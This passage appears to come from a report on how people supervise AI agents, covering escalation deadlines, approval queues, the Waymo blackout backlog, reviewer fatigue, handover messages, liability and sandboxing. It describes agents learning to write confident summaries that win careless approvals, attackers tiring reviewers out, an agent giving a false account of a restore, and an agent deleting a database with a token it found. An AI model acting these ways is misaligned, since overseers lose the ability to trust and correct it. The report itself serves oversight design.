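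The cost of delay can also rise while the agent waits. With an average reply time of 20 minutes, each further minute of waiting is worth about $5. If delay costs $2 a minute while a shop is closed and $10 a minute once it opens at 9, the agent should wait until 9 and then take the default if nobody has replied.

A hard deadline, such as a flight that leaves at six, also limits the wait. The agent has to stop waiting early enough to carry out the default. If rebooking takes ten minutes and has to be complete by six, the agent can wait until 5:50 at the latest.

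*G* is the weakest part of this calculation because it depends on how well the human decides. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If the agent refuses by default and the supervisor approves nearly everything, an answer may be worse than no answer. In that case, *G* is negative, and the agent shouldn't wait even if waiting does no harm.

A company can estimate *r* from its records of how long supervisors took to reply, including the requests they never answered. If it leaves those requests out, its supervisors will look more responsive than they are. People who know how much harm a wrong or late decision would do should set *G* and *w* for each type of action before the agent starts work. An agent that estimates these values itself during a task could easily justify going ahead by overestimating the harm from delay.

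### When no default is safe

The waiting rule works only if the default is tolerable, and sometimes it isn't. Suppose an agent has shut down a shop's old payment system and then finds that the new one records some payments twice. If the agent waits with both systems off, the shop can't sell anything. If it undoes the change, the shop may lose track of payments the new system has already taken. If it continues with the new system, it may charge more customers twice.

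A feature of Electric Elves suggests what to do about such cases. Users could forbid their agent from taking particular actions in particular situations, even if its calculation favoured them. For example, a user could forbid Friday from deciding alone while the user was in the office at the time of a meeting. If a user's rules prohibited every possible action in some situation, the planner treated the situation itself as forbidden and ruled out any earlier action that might lead to it.

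For the payment system, this means the company should examine the halfway state before the agent starts. If none of the agent's defaults would be acceptable in that state, the agent shouldn't switch off the old system unless a person is available. Bainbridge gave similar advice about industrial plants, but she applied it to whether engineers should build the process at all. A company can apply it to individual tasks and still use the agent for everything else.

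The task may become acceptable if someone is there to help. A driver can turn on the UN-regulated system only while belted into the driver's seat and available to take over. An agent could likewise ask the developer to confirm that she will be at her desk for the next 20 minutes, and begin the switch only after she says yes. It should do all the preparation beforehand so that she stays no longer than necessary. She might still be called away, so her promise doesn't remove all the risk, but it does reduce it. If nobody can be present, the switch should wait until somebody can, or until engineers have made it reversible.

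Keeping an agent switched off doesn't help when the emergency would happen anyway. An agent that protects a hospital's network might find an infected computer that controls medical equipment. Disconnecting the computer could interrupt a patient's treatment, but leaving it connected could let the attack reach other machines. The most cautious-looking default, holding, would leave it connected. The hospital's staff should therefore consult the doctors and nurses who use the machines and decide in advance which ones the agent may disconnect without an answer.

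## What happens when one person supervises many agents?

An escalation can also go unanswered because the supervisor is busy with a different agent. A Level 3 driver only has to take over one car, but someone who supervises twenty agents may find six of them waiting at once. The last of the six waits while the supervisor makes five other decisions, and its time budget keeps running down before its request is even read.

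### Fan-out

In robotics, *fan-out* is the number of robots one person can handle at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a formula for it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), based on how long a robot can work acceptably without attention (neglect time) and how long a person must then spend on it before leaving it alone again (interaction time).

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

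If an agent works for 15 minutes and then needs a one-minute decision, fan-out is 16. The supervisor can give each of 16 agents a minute in turn and get back to the first just as it needs help again.

The result depends heavily on that one minute. If the supervisor needs ten minutes to consider a question properly, which was the rough estimate for someone returning to digital work, fan-out drops to 2.5. So a person who supervises 16 such agents is either getting easy questions or not thinking much about the answers.

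The formula also assumes that agents escalate one at a time. In 2008, Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting times to it and applied it to simulated drones. The number of drones one operator could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators didn't immediately notice that a drone needed them. Escalations should shorten that delay, since the agent signals that it needs help, but several can still arrive at once.

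### A queue of one-minute decisions

Suppose each agent asks for a decision four times an hour, and the supervisor takes an average of one minute to answer. Ten agents then send 40 requests an hour to someone who could answer 60. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from request to answer is:

$$R = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Here *μ* is the number of requests the supervisor can answer in an hour, and *λ* is the number that arrive. With ten agents, *R* is 1/(60 − 40) of an hour, or 3 minutes. With 14 agents, it is 1/(60 − 56) of an hour, or 15 minutes. Four extra agents raise the workload by 40% and make the wait five times as long, because the supervisor has only four spare minutes an hour to clear any backlog. With 15 agents, requests arrive as fast as the supervisor can answer them, and the queue grows without limit.

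In the model, requests arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate. The supervisor answers them one at a time in order of arrival and never takes a break. Many decisions are short and a few are long. If every decision took exactly one minute, the average response would take 2 minutes with 10 agents and 8 minutes with 14.

The constant rate is the least realistic of these assumptions. An agent that stops to wait for an answer can't raise another request while it waits, so the queue can never be longer than the number of agents. The table compares a constant rate with agents that stop and wait. In the last two columns, each agent works for an average of 15 minutes between getting an answer and asking again.

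| Agents | Average response if agents keep asking while they wait | Average response if agents stop and wait | Share of time that stopped agents spend waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 12% |
| 14 | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 16% |
| 20 | Grows without limit | 6 minutes | 28% |
| 30 | Grows without limit | 15 minutes | 50% |

Agents that stop and wait for the supervisor send no new requests, which limits the queue but leaves them idle. With 30 agents, the supervisor is always busy and the company gets the work of only 15. Each additional agent adds almost no output and makes every request wait about a minute longer.

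The second column applies to agents that set a blocked action aside and carry on with other work. This default keeps each agent productive, but an agent that keeps running into new questions lengthens the queue where its first question is waiting.

### Idle agents at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

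An employee on a 40-hour week would reach the six-to-one ratio with 240 agent hours, or fewer than two agents running day and night. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that each employee watches six agents at a time.

The agents also spent a lot of time waiting for people, though press accounts disagree about how much. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* both report that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for human input. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports this too, but its summary attributes 80% of session *delays* to waiting for people. Those are different claims. If an agent is idle for ten minutes of a 100-minute session and spends eight of those minutes waiting for a person, people cause 80% of the delay, but the agent waits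 for them for only 8% of the session.

Session time is probably the right reading. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a detailed blog post about the study, Hochstein (2026) also reports that agents spend more time waiting for human input than working.

The 80% idle time includes time when agents have finished their work and have no new instructions, so it doesn't measure how long escalations go unanswered. It probably also includes hours when people have gone home. If someone leaves a session open around the clock, it will be 80% idle even if the agent works for nearly five hours a day. Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so a company might reasonably prefer to keep agents waiting rather than people.

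The better evidence of strain is how employees spend their time. The share of their interactive sessions that went on managing agents, such as building monitoring tools, rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today. (This is a share of sessions, so it doesn't mean that employees spent 22% of their hours this way.)

They also couldn't have read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein cites the study's estimates that reading one week's output at 250 words a minute would take 12 hours for someone in marketing, 43 for someone in finance and 424 for an engineer or researcher. An engineer who read for a full 40-hour week would get through less than a tenth of it. Much of that text is presumably routine, but someone or something still has to choose which parts the engineer should read.

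A supervisor with a long queue can't tell from the agents' messages which to open first. One engineer in the study complained that an agent sounds as alarmed when its request is trivial, like opening a juice box, as when it has the equivalent of a bleeding finger.

### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing.

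Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but occasionally send a remote employee a request to confirm their choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. However, the blackout caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed replies, which left cars adding to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller outages.

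The remote employees answer questions while the car drives, so their job resembles an agent supervisor's much more than a Level 3 driver's does.

As a result, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, of a hearing that city supervisors held in March 2026. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews, who were calling about the stopped cars. In one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

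SFCTA also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That number may count stops rather than separate cars, because Fortune reported at the time that Waymo operated hundreds of robotaxis in the city. The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how well the system coped, because Waymo hasn't said how many of them needed a human answer or how long those answers took. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many cars each remote operator covers.

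Waymo suspended its service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since begun giving the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and didn't look like a software fault. The company couldn't help so many cars at once, and he thought it should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have trouble. He is right about the suspension, but management and software are harder to separate than he suggests. Engineers had programmed the cars to ask about something they could usually do unaided. Asking was a sensible precaution for any one car and became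 a hazard only when hundreds of cars did it on the same evening.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings calls on the US government to regulate remote operations and require companies to keep backup operators for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both support requiring additional permits for robotaxi fleets above a certain size. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, which could stop thousands of robotaxis while emergency crews need the roads.

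An earthquake could also cut the connection between the cars and the people who answer them, and backup operators would then be no help. Before Waymo explained the backlog, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* whether the blackout had already cut that connection. Smith writes that a car is arguably a Level 3 system, even with nobody in the driver's seat, if it pauses in a live lane until someone answers when a human driver wouldn't. On this view, Waymo's remote staff had become the fallback for a whole fleet, with each person on call for several cars at once.

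### Requests that arrive together

Companies can plan for a large number of requests if each one has a separate cause. Suppose a company runs 300 agents, each of which asks for a decision four times an hour. They will average 200 requests every ten minutes, and if the requests are independent, the total will be between about 170 and 230 in 95% of those periods. A team of 25 supervisors, who can answer 250 one-minute requests in that time, will nearly always keep up.

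Suppose a login service that all the agents use breaks down, and all 300 ask for help within a minute. The same 25 supervisors need 12 minutes to answer everyone once. If the fault persists and each agent needs help again after 1.5 minutes of work instead of 15, each agent will wait about 10.5 minutes for every 1.5 minutes it works. The company would need more than 120 supervisors to prevent these waits.

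This is why the average number of requests is the wrong basis for staffing. When agents get stuck independently, some are quiet while others need help, so the total becomes steadier as the fleet grows. Requests with a shared cause arrive together, so a larger fleet doesn't even them out. Waymo could have learned little about a large outage from small ones, because the small ones presumably never affected enough cars at the same time.

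AI agents may be even more prone to this than robotaxis. Many of a company's agents run on the same model and use the same databases and passwords, so one expired password or confusing policy change can stop them all, whereas a power cut leaves robotaxis outside the affected area running.

Stopped agents can also cause further requests, which the queue model ignores. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the blackout. He suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. Software agents can block each other in the same way if one locks a file that five others need. Answering requests in order of arrival is then a mistake, because the supervisor could free all six agents by answering the one with the lock.

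### Shortening the queue

A company can shorten the queue by putting urgent requests first, adding supervisors, answering similar requests together, or having its agents ask less. The table shows three of these applied to the 14 agents that kept asking while they waited. All the figures still assume that requests are independent.

| Change | Average response |
|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes |
| Answer the most urgent tenth of requests first | 2 minutes for urgent requests, 16 for the rest |
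| Add a second supervisor who shares the queue | 1.3 minutes |
| Halve the number of requests | 1.9 minutes |

Answering urgent requests first cuts their wait by 13 minutes and adds barely a minute to the others. But somebody has to know which requests are urgent. If every agent marks its own as an emergency, they all wait 15 minutes again. Anthropic's staff have tried using an agent to sort other agents' requests, according to Hochstein. A company could also set priorities by type of action beforehand, so that a half-finished database change always comes before a question about wording. In a blackout, priority might get a car out of an ambulance's way sooner, but it doesn't make the supervisors any faster overall.

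A second supervisor helps everyone, but each of the two is then idle more than half the time, which is expensive. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a customer-service agent at a bank, and the AI model's usage charges only 20 to 25%. Doubling the oversight staff would raise that variable cost by about three-quarters. These are a consultancy's own estimates, and they will differ for work such as programming, where agents use the model much more heavily. Still, they show why companies are tempted to staff for the average workload. Companies could keep a cheaper reserve of people who normally do other work and help when the queue grows, as long as those people practise often enough to be useful.

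Batching means answering similar requests together. Suppose a supervisor spends one minute on each decision, 40 seconds understanding the general problem and 20 on the particular case. Ten separate decisions take ten minutes, but handling them together takes only four, because the supervisor has to understand the general problem just once. Requests with a shared cause are more alike, so batching works best when one cause produces enough requests at once to overwhelm the queue. Waymo's update is an extreme version, because giving every car the same information about the outage settles the question before any car asks.

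When a supervisor answers similar cases together, one wrong answer applies to all of them. A supervisor who approves 50 similar deletions at once may miss the one that affects a live database, and people already let most dangerous commands through when they see them one at a time. The software should therefore check that the cases are alike and hold back any that differ.

Cutting unnecessary requests helps the 14 agents almost as much as adding a second supervisor, without the extra salary. McKinsey also recommends this change. On McKinsey's figures for the bank, halving human oversight would save more than a third of the variable cost, while halving AI model charges, which companies tend to concentrate on, would save at most an eighth. Automated reviewers can handle some of the remaining requests.

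Deciding which requests are unnecessary is harder. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times from Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, argues that a bank should be able to name the risk that each human check controls. It suggests looking at where people catch serious problems, where they change what the agent was going to do, and where they only add delay. This is a good test, but a check that rarely changes anything may still be worth keeping if the rare case is bad enough. Waymo's confirmations might have passed this test on an ordinary day, when a reply took little time and an occasional mistake at a junction could injure someone. So a company should also consider what would happen if every agent needed the same check at once.

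Removing the requests that arrive steadily wouldn't prevent a spike, either. The company has to find the questions that a single event could make all its agents ask, and either answer them in advance or limit how many agents are exposed to that event. It can also follow Koopman's advice and stop giving agents new work as soon as the queue begins to grow. Waymo could do this only by getting its cars, some carrying passengers, off crowded streets, but a company can leave agents switched off if they haven't begun their next tasks.

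## Can supervisors be kept ready to decide?

A shorter queue gives a supervisor more time for each request, but the supervisor still has to use that time well. Carmakers and AI companies have both tried to keep people ready by monitoring them, starting with whether anyone is there, which is the easiest thing to detect.

### Presence checks

A driver-monitoring system usually uses a camera to track the driver's eyes, eyelids and head. At Level 2, it checks that the driver is watching the road, while at Level 3 it checks only that the driver is able to respond.

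OpenAI gave its browsing agents a similar check, called watch mode, for sensitive sites such as email. In ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, watch mode paused the work when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in its Atlas web browser also paused on some sites to make sure the user was watching. On those sites, the user had to keep watching the agent work, as a Level 2 driver has to keep watching the road.

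OpenAI has since withdrawn both products. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says the agent is no longer available, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. The replacement is ChatGPT Work, which can keep working on a project for hours, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

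ChatGPT Work has a browser that runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user leaves. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the browser pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, for example before a payment, but does not list the user's absence as a reason to pause. OpenAI has therefore moved from a Level 2 arrangement on sensitive sites to something much closer to Level 3.

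Users may not have lost much protection, because presence is weak evidence of readiness. Software can detect an open window or a mouse movement, so a supervisor who is reading the news with the window open looks present, while one who is sitting still and studying a command may look inactive. Eye tracking wouldn't establish readiness either, since the Volvo drivers hit an object they had seen.

A presence check is more useful for finding out whether a supervisor can be reached in time, as Level 3 requires of a driver, than whether she understands a decision. To check her understanding, the software has to ask her a question about the decision.

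### Does oversight wear people down?

A supervisor who is present and paying attention may still have lost the ability to judge the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in four steps that supervising agents causes this loss, or in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer".

1. Judging an agent's work takes critical thinking, knowledge of the task and awareness of what the agent is doing.
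2. People keep these abilities by using them, and the agent now does the work that gave them practice. Beginners may never develop the abilities at all.
3. Supervisors therefore rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that the agent will do exactly what its plan says.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the agent, careless approvals teach it to produce whatever people approve easily.

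The first three steps update Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants. The fourth is new, because the automation in those plants didn't learn from its operators.

Suppose an agent writes 100 plans, ten of which contain a harmful step. If it points out the risky steps in its summaries, a tired supervisor refuses six of the ten and approves 94 plans. If it writes short, confident summaries, she refuses only one and approves 99. Training that rewards approvals will favour the confident summaries even if nobody intends it to, and nine harmful steps will get through instead of four.

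Developers could correct the score by checking a sample of approved plans afterwards and penalising the agent for harmful ones. If the agent gained a point for each harmless approval and lost a point for each harmful one, the informative summaries would score higher, by 86 to 81. But this check requires a reviewer who can find the harm the supervisor missed.

Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility, and it depends on developers using approvals in training. Their closest evidence is about chatbots. Users prefer more flattering models and trust them more, so training on users' ratings can reward flattery. It's reasonable to expect a similar effect from training on approvals, but an agent's mistakes often show up later, when a test fails or a customer complains, and developers can train on those results too.

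The evidence that people lose skills is better. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a 2025 study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors, so something else may also have changed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is much weaker evidence because writing an essay is a different task from reviewing an agent's work.

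### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

Mitchell and colleagues propose more than twenty remedies, some for companies that build agents and others for companies that use them. The evidence for these remedies varies a lot, and most of it comes from other kinds of work.

One option is to have supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Across these three designs combined, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most.

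Deciding first can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. So the method makes people more independent, which helps only if their own judgement is good.

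When a decision is between real alternatives, the software can show the supervisor the situation and ask what she would do before it reveals the agent's recommendation. This doesn't suit every approval, because she can't form a view on a command she hasn't seen, and nobody would do this for fifty routine commands a day. A lighter version is to ask a single question before a high-stakes approval, such as which assumption the approval depends on. Mitchell and colleagues call these questions reasoning probes. If they appeared often, supervisors would probably click through them without thinking.

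### Planted errors

A company can also plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether supervisors catch them, as Anthropic did in its experiment with testers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Airports already use similar software, which inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then alerts the screener to the insertion.

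Planted errors might improve vigilance as well as measure it, because they make errors less rare. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay ready to report targets when they became rare again. They also found that rarity mainly affects how willing people are to report a target, not how well they can tell targets from other objects. So if planted errors help supervisors catch more dangerous actions, supervisors will probably also refuse more harmless ones.

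Measuring one person takes a long time. Suppose a supervisor sees 50 prompts a day and one in a hundred is a planted error. After eight working weeks she has seen 20 of them. If she caught ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A company can measure a team or a type of request fairly quickly by pooling results, but it can't tell whether one person had a bad week. The software must also block the planted action if she approves it. The errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to recognise the tests.

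Other measures don't require planted errors. A company could check whether supervisors spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, or whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether an agent's messages become more confident and easier to skim as its supervisor tires, which would be an early sign of the loop they fear. They acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their behaviour to the measure. For example, a supervisor scored on review time could leave the window open for longer.

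### Rotation, practice and separate roles

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a job with AI and doing it without. A 1996 experiment supports the second kind of rotation. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. Participants missed most of the display's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and detected significantly more failures after the automation took over again.

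This is encouraging because ten minutes is a short time, but the experiment covered only a few short sessions, too few to establish whether the benefit lasts for months. Moving supervisors between agents also takes time, because each new supervisor has to work out what the agent has been doing. A company should therefore move them when a task ends, not halfway through a database change.

Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve skill over those longer periods. A 2014 study of 16 airline pilots, by Stephen Casner and colleagues, suggests what to practise. In a Boeing 747 simulator, the pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. For someone who supervises coding agents, the equivalent would be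 working out what has gone wrong in a half-finished change, which is probably better practice than writing routine code by hand. But the study compared skills at one time and didn't test a practice programme, so we can still only guess how much practice people need.

Separating roles means the person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from approving it. A developer who wants her software released at 9 a.m. has a reason to approve a request at 8:55. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers should drop targets for output volume and reward careful reviewing. These proposals are sensible, and accountants have long separated the person who requests a payment from the person who authorises it. But no experiment has tested the proposals with agents. An outsider also knows less about the work. In the shop example, an independent reviewer might not have known that the accounts department still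 used the old column.

### Objections, and people's dislike of friction

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. This difference makes agents harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Experienced users of Claude Code have already changed how they supervise, though perhaps not in a way that would help them catch a single dangerous command.

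Better explanations and records are not enough to solve the problem. An explanation helps only a supervisor who can judge it, and it may be wrong or bias the supervisor towards the agent's conclusion. A better interface also can't make up for the fatigue caused by an exhausting shift.

The third objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as agents get better at doing what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that agents trained on human preferences inherit the weaknesses of the people who rate them. They note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and see this as a further loss of human correction. But this trend would also weaken the feedback loop they describe, because a careless approval can do less damage if developers don't train on it.

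A more practical problem is that people dislike the remedies. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that best stopped them from accepting wrong suggestions. The radiologists who decided first also found the AI's advice less useful, even though deciding first didn't slow them down, so wasted time can't fully explain the dislike. A company that sells agents will lose customers if its product is annoying, and users often switch off safeguards when they can. Employers can insist on these safeguards more easily than software companies can, provided they reserve them for the few decisions that justify them.

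### What a handover message should contain

Even a well-practised supervisor needs the right information when an escalation arrives. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that the big agent platforms now handle approvals in similar ways. The agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information, and resumes only after the supervisor makes an explicit decision, which the software records. Some platforms also let the supervisor edit the action instead of only approving or rejecting it.

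That leaves open what the information should be. A supervisor coming back from something else needs to know the agent's goal, what it has done, why it stopped, what evidence it has, what state it has saved, and what she can choose. The coding agent in the shop might have sent this instead:

> The address clean-up is almost finished and all the tests pass. I just need to remove the unused column. OK to proceed?

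The message gives her almost nothing to judge. It also steers her towards a yes, because "almost finished" and "just" make the deletion sound minor, and "unused" assumes the answer to the main question. A better version might look like this:

| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| Decision | Delete the old address column from the live customer database? Please answer before the release at 9 a.m. tomorrow. |
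| Goal | Remove the outdated address field from the shop's software. |
| Progress | Eleven files edited and all tests passing, in a test copy. Customers still have the old version. |
| Reason for stopping | Your rules require approval for changes to the live database. |
| Evidence | Nothing in the shop's code reads the column. An account named "finance" read it on 1 September and 1 October, for an unknown purpose. Reports outside the shop's code: not checked. |
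| Saved state | All edits saved. Database backup from 1:50 p.m., restore not tested. |
| Options | (1) Keep the column and finish everything else, which will happen if you don't answer. (2) Ask the finance department first. (3) Delete now. Only the backup could bring the data back. |

This version takes a minute to read and shows the one puzzling fact to the person most likely to understand it. It also includes what the agent didn't check, which a confident summary would leave out. She can see from the deadline and the default what will happen if she stays in her meeting.

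But the agent still chooses what goes into the table. If it had never looked at the database's access records, the table would have left out the finance account and still looked just as neat and complete. That could be worse than the careless message, because a supervisor may take good organisation as a sign of good checking. The list of options can also mislead if it leaves out the best one.

An attacker could exploit this. Bengio and colleagues cite work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers showing human reviewers harmless-looking summaries, or wearing them down with requests until they approve without reading.

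Some of this is preventable if ordinary software, not the model, fills in the facts it can look up, such as the exact command, the number of records affected, the recent access history and the time of the last backup. This information would have helped Jason Lemkin, whose agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore his database. For important decisions, the supervisor could see these facts before the agent's recommendation. Reviewers can also compare a sample of agents' summaries with the raw logs afterwards, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. None of this helps with facts that nobody thought to look up, so the supervisor also needs an easy way to question the agent before she decides.

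### Who is responsible for a bad approval?

The European Union's AI Act puts much of the burden of preventing harmful approvals on the company that supplies the system rather than on the supervisor. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) analyses Article 14 of the Act, which requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, although knowing about a bias doesn't reliably protect anyone from it.

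Gardhouse and colleagues find two weaknesses in this. The Act doesn't clearly require the company using the system to carry out the oversight measures the supplier specifies. That company must choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't specify how many agents one person may supervise or how long each review should take. Article 14 also assumes that people can follow what the system is doing while it runs, and that it can be stopped in a safe state. An agent may have no such state, as the half-finished database change shows.

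The EU has postponed the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many agents will fall outside the rules even then, because an agent isn't high-risk simply because it acts alone. The shop's coding agent almost certainly wouldn't qualify. Other cases are hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

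In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how human operators can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent when responsibility is not divided fairly. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, automation and poorly designed displays had helped to confuse the operators, but public accounts concentrated on their mistakes.

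Approval prompts can easily create a moral crumple zone. Someone who answers 200 of them a day will eventually approve something harmful, and the record will show a clear human decision. That doesn't excuse every careless approval. A supervisor who had an hour, a clear message and a single request deserves more blame than one who had 30 seconds and a message describing the column as unused.

Some Level 3 laws handle this better because they don't hold people responsible for driving they were allowed to ignore. Germany's Road Traffic Act lets the driver turn away from the traffic while the system drives, although they legally remain the driver. They must stay ready and take over promptly when the car issues a takeover request or obvious circumstances require it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further. While an approved system is driving, the person in the driver's seat generally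 can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. The person keeps other duties, such as having insurance. The protection ends once they take over or run out of time to respond to a takeover request. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The handover remains awkward because a driver can be legally in charge while still steadying the car. Judging the driver fairly during that period means considering the situation the car handed over.

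Agent suppliers and their customers could divide responsibility similarly in their contracts. The supplier would answer for harmful actions that the agent should have escalated but didn't. The customer would answer for its supervisors' decisions, as long as the request came in time and contained the facts needed to decide. After an accident, investigators would need to know what the supervisor saw, how long she had and how many other requests were waiting, so the software should record this along with her answer.

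## Can agents be built so that no rescue is needed?

A Level 4 car doesn't need a driver ready to take over, because it can bring itself to a stable stop when something goes wrong. People can still advise it, as Waymo's remote staff do, but in a true Level 4 design a late answer only delays the passengers.

An agent would meet the same standard if every question it asked could go unanswered without harm. Its supervisor would still make decisions, some of them important, but never in a hurry. One way to test a design is to imagine that the supervisor is unreachable for a week. The agent is close to Level 4 if the only effect is that the work is a week late, but it still depends on rescue if customers lose their data.

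### Limiting what the agent can reach

An agent can't delete a database that it has no permission to change. If the access token that PocketOS's agent found had worked only in the test environment, the agent's command would have failed even if nobody was watching.

Many permissions are broader than they look. Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code let it run any shell command. Another 43% let it run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files.

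*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, a system that checks each action against privilege rules. It can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. That is a sensible default, since an unnecessary restriction usually just delays the work. But every request for wider permissions is another escalation, and some agents need permission to change the live database to do their job.

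An isolated workspace, or sandbox, gives the agent its own copy of the files and cuts it off from other systems, so its mistakes stay in the copy. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot study of agents that configure computer networks, supports this approach. It found that agents completed more of their tasks when they had simpler, higher-level commands, but damaged other things just as often. The separation between customers' networks limited the damage.

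Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the internet or the host computer breaks the isolation. The agent's work also has to leave the sandbox before anyone can use it.

### Holding changes back

Staging means the agent prepares a change and something else releases it later. Programmers already do this with pull requests, which are code changes proposed for review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published to promote auto mode, quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. He could sleep while it worked because the changes would wait for his review.

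But a pull request holds back only the code until someone reviews it. Shi and DiFranzo point out that by then the agent's tests may have called an outside service, or one of its commands may have exposed a secret.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that holds back these other effects as well.

1. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy, and its outgoing messages and requests go into an outbox that doesn't send them yet.
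2. Cordon records where each piece of information came from. If the agent summarises a log that contains a password, Cordon treats the summary as sensitive too.
3. Before releasing anything, Cordon checks all the changes and messages together against the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and the company's policy.
4. If they pass, Cordon applies the changes and sends the messages. If not, it discards them.

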